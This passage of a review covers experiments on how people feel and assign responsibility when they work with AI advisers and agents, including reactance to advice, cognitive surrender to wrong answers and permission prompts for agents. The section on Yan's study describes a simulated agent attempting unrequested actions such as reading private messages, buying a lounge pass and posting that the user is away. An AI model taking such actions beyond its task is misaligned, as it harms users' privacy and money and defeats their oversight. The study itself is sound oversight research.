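| Study 1 (302 people) | Themselves, in imagination | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Study 2 (602 people), serious harm | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Study 2, minor harm | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Study 3 (296 people) | Themselves, in imagination | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Study 4 (601 people) | Themselves, in imagination | 55.6 | 45.3 |
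| Study 4 | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

(For serious harm in Study 2, the paper's overview gives 65.6 with an AI partner. The 64.6 in the text fits the other statistics better.)

The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner in every row. The effect was moderately large except in Study 1. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't register their analyses in advance, but it would be hard to produce the same pattern in four samples by accident.

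AI partners were compared only with human partners, not with working alone. People who imagined themselves in a team with an AI put the slider between 48 and 59, whereas someone who had made the error alone would presumably have put it near 100. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing felt responsibility, as it did for the cadets. It shows only that an AI partner reduces it less than a human partner would.

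In the serious-harm version of Study 2, answers varied much more when the employee's partner was an AI system (standard deviation 22.7 points) than when it was another human (10.8 points). When both partners were human and there was no evidence, most people seem to have split the responsibility roughly equally. The average rise with an AI partner therefore combines answers from people who gave the human nearly all the responsibility and people who gave the AI a large part of it.

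Study 4 also compares how participants imagined judging themselves with how they judged others. They assigned themselves about 8 points less than they assigned the employee when the partner was AI, and about 10 points less when it was human. This gap looks like ordinary self-protection, and having an AI partner changed it little.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people hold the human responsible because they see the AI as less autonomous. In Study 2, participants rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI partner, and this difference accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect in a mediation analysis. Two other explanations had less support. Having an AI partner didn't significantly threaten people's sense of their own worth, and beliefs about whether the AI had a mind didn't account for the effect.

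Real users might react differently from people reading a story. They know how hard they looked at a file, what the AI system recommended and how tempting it was to agree, none of which the story included. The story also presented the team as responsible from the start, so participants could only decide how to divide the responsibility.

### Handing over the dishonest part

If machines relieve people of some responsibility, people may use them for things they would rather not do themselves. Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments with over 8,000 people. In the basic task, people reported a die roll, either themselves or through a machine, and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Nearly everyone was honest when they reported the roll themselves, but most people cheated when they could give the machine a general goal, such as making more money, without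 telling it to lie.

Delegating a task to a machine is the reverse of taking its advice, because the person starts the action and the machine works out the details. The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter a great deal. Someone who tells a machine to report a six when the die shows a two has to state the lie, while someone who asks for higher profits leaves the lie to the machine. In the interview *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis argues that interfaces should make it harder for people to "hide behind the machine". He still puts the user first among those responsible, especially when the user encourages the dishonest behaviour.

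How responsible people felt is only one possible explanation for what they did in these experiments. Some may have felt fully responsible but expected others to blame them less. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* studies a similar problem and also measures how people assign responsibility. Participants divided money between themselves and a recipient, and could involve an AI system in the decision. Compared with other participants, those who involved the AI gave significantly less and tended to assign it more responsibility.

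People with more generous preferences involved the AI more often, which should have raised the amounts given if nothing else had changed. It therefore seems more likely that the AI made it easier for people who dislike being selfish to keep the money than that selfish people were keener to involve it. It is unclear whether people involved the AI because they already thought it was responsible, or assigned it responsibility afterwards as an excuse.

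Billing employees have fewer chances to exploit an agent in this way. But an employee with a target for closing complaints could still tell it to "resolve these quickly" and then approve whatever it proposed, without ever having to decide to overlook anyone's discount.

### Following wrong answers

People can also give up their part in a decision when they aren't trying to avoid blame. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who define "cognitive surrender" as adopting a machine's judgement as one's own without thinking it through. Participants solved logic puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others confidently but wrongly.

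The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory and 81 online. Without the chatbot, people got about 46 per cent of the puzzles right. With it, they got 71 per cent right when its answers were correct and 31 per cent right when its answers were wrong. These averages include people who never opened the chat. Those who opened it followed correct answers more than 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones about 80 per cent. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers had misled them.

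In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second time limit lowered overall accuracy, but people still relied heavily on the chatbot. In the third, with 450 people, half received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so either could explain the improvement. The feedback alone would have shown them that the chatbot was sometimes wrong, which the billing employee doesn't learn until customers call.

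Shaw and Nave apparently didn't ask people how responsible they felt, but their results are still relevant to felt responsibility. Confidence in one's own answer usually accompanies that feeling, and the results show that this confidence can grow while a person's contribution shrinks. A confident employee might sincerely say "that was my decision" after only reading the agent's answer and finding it plausible.

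People who accept responsibility may still not step in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which respondents generally said they accepted responsibility while using a self-driving car. But their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency, and those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to do so.

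Shaw recommends forming an answer before consulting the AI, then using the AI to challenge that answer. He also thinks researchers should let people consult a working AI system and choose when to do so, because showing them a made-up AI answer in a story isn't equivalent. By that standard, the loan stories used by Nyilasy and colleagues provide little evidence of how people would behave with an AI partner, though they may still be reasonable evidence of how outsiders assign blame.

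### Why the results point in different directions

The two results that seem to conflict most do so because they used different comparisons. The cadets felt less responsible with an AI adviser than without one, while the people imagining a loan team took more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human colleague. The same person could show both effects. The billing employee might feel less responsible for the lost discount than if they had picked the tariff unaided, but more than if a senior colleague had recommended it.

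The studies also differ in their outcomes. The loan stories always ended badly, and people have more reason to disown a failure than a success. The cadets had to choose between two kinds of possible harm, and the puzzle-solvers hurt nobody. To find out how much the outcome matters, an experiment would have to give everyone the same advice on the same kind of case and randomize whether it turned out well. It would also need to account for timing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) point out that most research has looked at single decisions with immediate outcomes. They use a game with several AI agents in which each decision affects later ones and the results arrive late. That is closer to the billing case, where the complaint comes a month after the approval, with other approvals in between.

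Ratings also depend on who gives them. The person who made the decision knows their own doubts and effort and has a reputation to protect, while an observer mostly sees someone who could have rejected the advice. This is probably why participants in Study 4 assigned more responsibility to the fictional employee than to themselves, and why Douer and Meyer's observers underestimated how reasonable it was to trust a good system.

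The ability to refuse may be the most important factor. Participants in the loan studies seem to have held the human responsible because they thought the human could have acted otherwise and the AI could not. The cadets and puzzle-solvers could all refuse the advice they received, unlike people under another person's orders, who also report less agency. But refusing was easy in these experiments because it didn't require justifying the decision to a manager or falling behind on a quota. An employee who faces such consequences for every rejection has less freedom to refuse, even with a "reject" button, and may feel less responsible as a result. A customer who is told that "a member of staff approved the change" will not know about this pressure.

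## Experiments on resistance to suggestions

Pressure to accept a suggestion can also make people reject it. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed his theory of reactance, partly to explain why children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told.

### Freedom, threat and reaction

*Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) divides reactance theory into four parts: a freedom, a threat to it, reactance itself, and an attempt to restore the freedom. People have to know they have the freedom and believe they can use it. An employee who has chosen tariffs for ten years has a freedom that the agent can threaten, but a new employee who has only ever clicked "approve" may not have one, and so may not mind the agent's proposals.

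A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise. Reactance is the unpleasant state that follows, and it should be stronger when the freedom matters more and the threat is larger. People can restore a freedom directly, by doing what they were told not to do, or indirectly, for instance by criticising whoever threatened it or exercising a related freedom. An employee who approves a proposal but overrules the agent on the next complaint may be restoring their freedom indirectly, which would be hard to detect from either decision alone.

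Brehm also thought that people could resist a suggestion they already agreed with. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, retell his example of Mr Smith, who usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons. One Sunday his wife tells him that he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and he now prefers to potter in his workshop. An employee who was about to choose the new tariff anyway might similarly resist a message telling them to choose it.

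### Telling reactance from good judgement

People may reject advice because it is bad, so a rejection doesn't prove reactance. Suppose 60 per cent of employees would choose tariff A without advice, and the agent then recommends against it. If the share falls to 40 per cent, the advice has persuaded some people. If it stays at 60, employees have ignored the advice. Only a rise, say to 80 per cent, suggests defiance, and researchers need a group that received no advice to detect it.

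People could sensibly go against an agent's advice more often if they think it is wrong more often than right. To rule out this explanation, an experiment has to give people the same advice from the same source and change only how much it threatens their freedom. If people think the advice is bad, it should put them off equally in both versions.

For many years, researchers did neither consistently. Reynolds-Tylus notes that it became too common to cite reactance whenever a persuasive message failed or backfired. Brehm himself thought that nobody could measure reactance directly. Dillard and Shen (2005) disagreed, and their questionnaire is now the usual measure. It first asks about the threat, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". People then rate how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they feel, and write down what they were thinking. Coders count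 the negative thoughts. (A shorter version, which *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* uses, just asks people whether their thoughts were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad.)

Dillard and Shen found that anger and negative thoughts were so closely connected that they were best treated as one reaction. But Levine and Kim (2017), in *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang*, found that insults and poor arguments produce the same combination. An employee who is irritated by a proposal and full of objections may therefore be responding to its poor quality.

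Asking about the threat separately helps with this problem. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) studied reactance to advice in an online experiment with 955 people. The theory's sequence, in which a perceived threat leads to reactance, fitted their data better than the alternatives. The threat questions don't fully solve the problem, though, since someone annoyed by bad advice may also be quick to agree that it "tried to manipulate me".

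Other scales measure how prone a person is to reactance in general. The most common is the Hong scale, which includes statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". The *Salzburger State Reactance Scale (SSR Scale)* measures the reaction to a particular event, including the experience of reactance, aggressive intentions and negative attitudes.

### Advice against a favourite

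Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran four experiments on whether people defy unsolicited advice. In the first, 130 students read about four granola bars. Bar C tasted better than bar B and had fewer calories, and bar A was better than bar D in both respects, so the only real choice was between A and C. The students then read a recommendation for or against B or C, either from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from a shopper in a taste test. Finally, they said which bar they would choose.

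| Advice | Chose C, advice from a shopper | Chose C, advice from the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| For C | 60% | 71% |
| Against C | 59% | 93% |
| For B | 61% | 87% |
| Against B | 69% | 71% |

The shopper's advice made no significant difference. The magazine's advice did, but it had the opposite of the intended effect when it conflicted with what the students could see for themselves. More of them chose C after the magazine warned against it than after it recommended it. They also found the decision harder and were much less satisfied with the experience of deciding (4.7 out of 10, against 8.8).

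Each group had only about 16 students, and no group chose without advice. The groups with the shopper are the best available substitute for such a group, and their choices suggest that about 60 per cent of students would have chosen C anyway. On that basis, the magazine's warning did provoke defiance.

The second experiment nearly provides the control needed to answer this question. All 90 students received advice from the magazine, either for or against C. Some expected that if they won a sample, they would get the bar they had chosen. The others expected a random bar, so the preference they stated wouldn't affect which one they got.

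| Advice from the magazine | Chose C, choice counted | Chose C, random bar |
|---|---|---|
| For C | 65% | 75% |
| Against C | 95% | 44% |

The same magazine warning against C had opposite effects depending on whether the choice counted. When it didn't count, fewer people chose C after the warning than after the recommendation. When it did, 19 of 20 students chose C after the warning. If they had merely thought the advice was bad, they should have rejected it in both cases.

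People may also think harder when they might have to eat the result. Fitzsimons and Lehmann accept that their experiment can't exclude this. But careful thought alone would probably have led people to choose C about equally often whichever advice they read, and only 65 per cent did so when the magazine recommended it. (A health magazine's warning might also make a bar sound tastier.)

In the third experiment, 119 students read the magazine's advice about C and later filled in the Hong scale. After the warning, 79 per cent of the half more prone to reactance chose C, compared with 36 per cent of the other half. After the recommendation, the two halves didn't differ significantly (53 and 63 per cent).

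These percentages work out to 33 of the 57 students who read the warning choosing C, and 36 of the 62 who read the recommendation, or 58 per cent of each group. About as many people followed the advice as defied it, so it seems to have had no effect overall. A company that looked only at its average approval rate could easily miss opposing reactions like these.

The fourth experiment replaced the granola bars with cars and the health magazine with *Car and Driver*. When the magazine advised against the best car, 92 per cent of the more reactance-prone students chose it, compared with 52 per cent of the others. This makes the tasty-bar explanation less likely. In both experiments, however, students filled in the scale after choosing, and someone who has just defied an expert may be more inclined to say they dislike being told what to do.

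Fitzsimons and Lehmann discuss software that makes recommendations online, but the students in their experiments read the advice in paper booklets. The students also had most of the relevant facts, at least with the granola bars, whereas an AI agent may have read a contract that the billing employee hasn't. An employee who knows this has a better reason than the students did to follow advice that looks wrong.

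The students always saw the options before the advice, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann doubt that people would react the same way if the advice came first or at the same time. Asking employees to form their own answer before seeing the agent's may therefore have a drawback, because it gives them a preference that the agent's answer can contradict.

### Wording, reasons and repetition

Forceful wording reliably increases reactance, but not by much. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between threatening language and reactance, so wording accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in reactance. Threatening language also made people angrier (a correlation of 0.21), and angrier people were less persuaded (−0.23). If forceful language affects persuasion only by making people angry, its effect is roughly the product of these two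 correlations, or −0.05, which would be hard to notice in practice.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, and found that results varied a lot between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the analysis, reports that most of the forceful messages used words like "must", while the gentler ones used words like "could" or "consider". But messages with more of these forceful features didn't make people feel more threatened. Changing "You must move this customer" to "Consider moving this customer" might help a little, but there is no reason to expect further benefit from removing every exclamation mark.

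Similar effects appear with automated systems. *Don't touch that dial* reports an experiment with about 500 people on smart thermostats that change their own settings. After allowing for other factors, the wording of the message accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in how much people felt their freedom was under threat, 8 per cent for anger and 4.5 per cent for negative thoughts. When the message didn't justify the change, people had somewhat more negative thoughts (by roughly 0.4 standard deviations) and felt somewhat angrier (by roughly 0.3). The evidence that a missing justification made people feel more threatened was weaker. Perhaps people disliked the lack of an explanation without seeing it as an attack on their freedom.

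Giving a reason may also delay reactance without preventing it. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, describe experiments in which people imagined that someone had barred them from viewing a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rate rose at once if the restriction seemed unjustified, and rose later if they received reasons for it.

If irritation builds up, repeated suggestions should meet more resistance, but the evidence for this is thin. In *The reactive spiral* (2024), people did a writing task that either provoked reactance or was harmless, then read a highly restrictive message. The two groups' intentions didn't differ significantly. However, the provoked group felt angrier and more threatened and had more negative attitudes, and a further analysis linked these reactions to weaker intentions. The earlier provocation was unrelated to the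 message, so an employee irritated by repeated calendar suggestions might also be less patient with a billing agent. But the experiment tested only one earlier provocation, so it provides little evidence about the effect of hundreds of suggestions in a day.

### Help nobody asked for

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) studied unsolicited help from AI. In the first experiment, 761 working adults imagined preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Some participants imagined asking for help, and the helper agreed. Others imagined receiving an unprompted message from the helper: "Hey, let me help you with this." In the second experiment, 571 people imagined using an AI add-on to PowerPoint. They either asked it for help, received an offer they could accept or decline, or received a draft presentation it had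 already made.

Participants rated their *self-threat*, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and how willing they would be to accept the help.

| Helper and kind of help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unsolicited | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unsolicited | 2.70 | 4.91 |
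| PowerPoint add-on, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint add-on, offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint add-on, already done | 2.84 | 5.08 |

People found unsolicited help more threatening than help they had asked for, whether it came from a human colleague or ChatGPT. The difference was three times as large for the colleague as for ChatGPT, where it accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Unsolicited help from the two was about equally threatening, but requested help was less threatening when it came from the colleague. Harari and Amir attribute the colleague's advantage to norms of give and take that don't extend to software.

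People welcomed AI help less than human help, whether or not they had requested it. They were about as willing to accept unsolicited help from Taylor as help they had requested from ChatGPT. Interruptions therefore explain only part of people's reluctance to use an AI assistant.

Self-threat also explains only part of the drop in willingness. In the first experiment, each extra point of self-threat was associated with 0.42 points less willingness. Unsolicited help from ChatGPT raised self-threat by 0.33 points, which would lower willingness by about 0.14 points, roughly a quarter of the actual drop. Much of the rest may arise because people who imagine asking for help have already decided that they want it, while those who receive an unprompted message may not need any.

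Self-threat is different from reactance. An employee can feel that the agent thinks they are incompetent without feeling less free to refuse, or can feel pushed around by software they consider much stupider than themselves. Harari and Amir acknowledge that a loss of control or autonomy may operate alongside self-threat, but they didn't set out to separate the two effects. Their participants read a story and never used the assistant, so the results concern what people expect to feel and do.

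Harari and Amir cite related findings from other kinds of research. In one study, practitioners strongly resisted AI systems that told them what to do, but were happy to use analysis that let them draw their own conclusions. For the billing employee, such analysis might be a screen that compares the customer's old and new bills without recommending either tariff. A field study found that workers often didn't use help they hadn't asked for, and that it risked interrupting them.

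### Whether refusing helps

If reactance is an urge to restore a freedom, acting on it should make people feel better. In Fitzsimons and Lehmann's second experiment, students who had read the warning and whose choice counted rated their confidence that they had chosen correctly at 9.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 in the other groups. The most reactance-prone students were also unusually confident after the warning about the car. But in the third experiment, they were more confident only than the less reactance-prone students who had read the same warning, and not than the other groups combined.

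Confidence in a choice differs from felt agency, and these students were also the least satisfied with the experience of deciding. They may have become confident by justifying a difficult decision to themselves, or the most confident students may have been the most willing to defy the magazine. The results fit Damen's finding that people who acted against a visible word felt about as much agency as with no word. But that finding doesn't show a recovery either, because nobody rated their agency between seeing the word and pressing the key. Researchers could test this better by asking people how much in control they feel before a suggestion appears, while they consider it and after they refuse it.

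Making suggestions easy to refuse should reduce reactance, since it leaves people's freedom almost intact. In Harari and Amir's second experiment, however, people felt about as threatened by an offer of help they could decline as by a draft that an add-on had already attached (p = 0.52). This is weaker evidence against a "reject" button than it seems, because both groups were free to refuse; people could have deleted the draft. Those offered help were also asked to upload their data first, while the draft was ready to use.

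People may be able to resist a suggestion only when they are free to refuse it. The students defied the magazine only when their choice counted. Steindl and colleagues describe a similar finding about restrictions by Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012). People resisted a restriction if they thought it might not take effect, but found reasons to accept it if they thought it was certain. The billing employee might therefore object more to a tariff change that is waiting for approval than to one the agent has already made.

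To reduce complaints about its agent, a company might remove the button for rejecting proposals, but it would then lose employees' sensible refusals along with the resentful ones. It could learn more by keeping the button and sending everyone the same mix of good and bad proposals, worded forcefully for some employees and neutrally for others. If forceful wording makes employees reject more of the good proposals, reactance is the likely cause. If it makes them reject fewer of the bad ones, the wording is pressuring them into accepting proposals they should reject.

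## Experiments on people who approve or reject proposals

In a typical priming experiment, someone sees a word, presses a key and hears a tone, all within a few seconds. The billing employee reads a proposal from a named system, decides whether it is good enough, and clicks a button that starts the system. At least six differences between these tasks could change how much agency people feel, so the earlier results may not apply to the billing employee.

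### From a key press to an approval

The last two columns of the table predict how each feature of an approval should change felt agency, compared with a priming trial.

| Feature | Priming trial | Approval | Agency over the click | Agency over what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible source | Hidden word, or a visible one with no stated author | Named system, often with reasons | Slightly down | Down |
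| Delay between cue and act | Usually under a second | Seconds to hours | No change while the proposal stays on screen, otherwise down | Same as for the click |
| Choosing or evaluating | Person picks a key | Person judges one option | Up if it's easy to agree, down if not | Down |
| Who carries out the action | Person | Agent | No change | Down |
| Delay before the outcome | Under a second | Seconds to months | No change | Down a lot |
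| Accountability | None | Person has to answer for the result | No change | Up, at least until something goes wrong |

The predictions about the source and the two delays come from the experiments on cues. In those experiments, a visible word lowered people's ratings far less than a delayed tone did, and a word heard 30 seconds before the act made little difference. A slow approval needn't weaken agency in the same way, because the proposal usually stays on the screen until the employee clicks, so the thought is still fresh however long they take.

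Evaluating an agent's work is a bigger change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what the user of an agent has to do at the same time: pursue their own goal, give permissions, check the agent's selections, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee the consequences. These tasks are different from picking a tariff. Limerick and colleagues describe work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over the movement stopped affecting people's sense of agency once they had control over the goal. Someone approving a proposal has complete control over the button press but little over the goal. If control over the goal matters most, a more responsive button won't increase their sense of agency.

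The agent also carries out the work after the person clicks to approve it, which may weaken the person's sense of agency. In the game that Didion and colleagues designed, people mostly judged that they had caused the final outcome only when their instruction had specified it. Accountability should strengthen the sense of agency. Participants in priming experiments don't have to answer for pressing the left key, but an employee who expects questions about a tariff has a reason to treat it as their own decision. Once the customer has lost money, though, the same expectation gives the employee a reason to disown the decision.

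The priming results are therefore a better guide to how much control people feel over the click than over the tariff. They may still matter when something goes wrong, because compatible primes seem to raise people's sense of control mainly when the outcome is unexpected, as *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* also reports. If that holds for approvals, an employee who agreed with the proposal at once might feel more control over the lost discount than one who hesitated, even though neither expected to lose it.

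### Approving an agent's actions one by one

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants did work similar to the billing employee's. The 113 participants with usable data, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions, including 11 that its tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages.

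One group chose whether to allow or deny each action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and left the other 10 for people to decide, including all 7 that went beyond what was requested. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows the share of prompts that people approved for each of the 7 unrequested actions.

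| Unrequested action | Approved every action | Model filtered first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
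| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who judged every action were selective, approving about 94 per cent of the necessary actions but only 40 per cent of the others. They took an average of about eight seconds per decision. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since the user can decide that calling the airport is a good idea. But a fifth of this group approved a public post saying that the user was away from home, which is harder to defend.

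More unrequested actions went ahead when people set rules in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive from the start. This can't explain the whole difference, because even with automatic refusals included, 60 per cent of the unrequested actions in this condition went ahead. Perhaps people felt they had already been careful when they wrote the rules. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so they may have differed from the others. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that judged every action remained reliable.

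This is one of the few approval experiments that asked people how much control they felt they had. People rated their control as high in all three conditions, and the ratings didn't differ reliably even though one group let through about 50% more unrequested actions than another. A company that asked its reviewers whether they felt in control would have learned little about how well they were stopping these actions. Yan also asked about effort, understanding and predictability, but not about responsibility.

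### One option or several

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how responsible people feel when an AI system limits their options. Its 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. In each one, the drone ran into trouble and six possible actions appeared on the screen. Depending on the group, an AI system greyed out none, two, four or five of them as unsafe. People had seven seconds to pick one of the remaining actions or reject them all. The correct action was available in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and people then rated their responsibility.

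Participants with one option felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference, so a single alternative was enough to keep people feeling responsible.

Nobody could have saved the last drone. People with only one option had good reason to think so, but the others could imagine that a different button would have worked. They therefore felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice, not because they could have prevented the crash. Faas and colleagues warn that this may tempt designers to add "pseudo-choices". For example, an employer could make the billing employee feel more responsible by listing a second tariff that no sensible person would pick.

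The one-option group resembles approvers, since its members could only accept or refuse what the machine had selected. But refusing did not help the drone, and people rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The billing employee's "reject" button usefully keeps the customer on the old tariff, so the employee may be closer to someone with two options, provided they see keeping the old tariff as a real alternative.

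People with one option made the most accurate decisions because the AI had left them only the correct action. Cutting the list from six options to two didn't improve accuracy, presumably because the AI had removed options that few people would have chosen. The only version that prevented more crashes was the one that made people feel less responsible. That trade-off depends on the AI being right, as it always was until the last video. When the single option is wrong, an approver who defers to it makes the wrong decision and also feels less responsible for it.

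### When the machine is wrong

Medical researchers have tested this with clinicians, mostly by measuring accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

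| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The table exaggerates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with no suggestion, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from losing good advice.

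*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* avoids this problem by recording people's assessments of an X-ray before and after they saw the AI's suggestion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. At those rates, the AI would improve overall accuracy unless it was wrong about three quarters of the time, or nearly 60 per cent of the time for students, though people would presumably stop trusting it long before that. People can therefore be more accurate with an AI than without it even if they are bad at catching its mistakes.

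Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than they were unaided. Warnings don't reliably prevent this. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

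Accuracy figures don't show whether clinicians who followed a wrong suggestion felt that the diagnosis was theirs. In a study of decision support described by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Swaroop and colleagues identified a group of "over-reliers" who put in less effort, felt less agency and thought they had less choice. This suggests that people who rely heavily on a machine may notice that they are contributing less. But the experimenters hadn't assigned anyone to rely on the machine, so people who already felt little agency may have been more willing to defer to it.

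### Changing how people review

The most common remedy is a *cognitive forcing function*, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people, against two designs that only explained the AI's recommendation and a version with no AI. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the explanations. On average, they were more helpful to people who enjoyed demanding mental work, so the reviewers who most needed help may have benefited least.

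*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and the designs failed particularly among those who disliked effortful thinking. The same paper cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A link to the discount clause in the old contract would make the billing agent's proposal easier to check, but an explanation such as "the new tariff is £8 a month cheaper" would not.

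Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on an agent's plan, a form many proposals now take. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a deliberate mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant ones. Participants judged how ready the work was twice. Between the two judgments, one group had to say what the AI must have assumed when it chose a particular step. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

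Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking both questions gave no extra benefit and may have been worse. However, participants found the "what if" question more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a review design based on reviewers' preferences.

Requiring employees to name an assumption behind a proposal may also be safer than requiring them to type a reason for approving it, because typing a reason could lead them to talk themselves into the proposal. An assumption such as "this customer has no existing discount" gives them something to check. But participants could choose the assumption from a ready-made list, and a real agent that had overlooked the discount might leave that assumption off its list.

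Letting people edit a proposal could also help. In the postcard experiment by Draxler and colleagues, editing raised people's sense of control, but a choice of three texts didn't. In the drone experiment, by contrast, a second option made a large difference. The outcomes may explain this, because people who have just watched a drone crash can easily wonder whether they should have pressed the other button, while a harmless postcard gives them nothing to regret. The experiments also measured different things, control in the postcard experiment and responsibility in the drone experiment.

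Employers can also tell reviewers they will have to answer for their decisions. Whether this makes reviewers more careful probably depends on what they expect to be blamed for, since someone who expects questions only about rejections has a strong incentive to approve.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this expectation would often be correct. They measure assigned responsibility, since the jurors judge a fictional doctor.

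Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In a case about a missed brain bleed, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

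The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so disagreeing with the machine made the outcome about 25 percentage points worse for the radiologist than agreeing with it. A billing employee who expects similar treatment is safer approving a doubtful proposal than rejecting it, even if rejecting it would be better for the customer.

Jurors blamed the doctor less when they were told how often the AI made mistakes. When the doctor and the AI had both missed the bleed, a third of jurors who knew how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong sided with the patient, compared with half of those who didn't know. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people who aren't told the error rate think AI "gets everything perfect".

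The order of work also matters to jurors. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it first without the AI and then again with it. After the single reading, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) after the double reading. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent for a story without AI, so reading the scan without the AI first may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with it.

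Jurors may have been more lenient because the radiologist formed an independent opinion, or because looking twice seems more diligent. An experiment in which the radiologist reads the images twice, both times after seeing the AI's result, would separate these explanations. It is also unclear whether a double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses something, according to the medical news site AJMC (2026).

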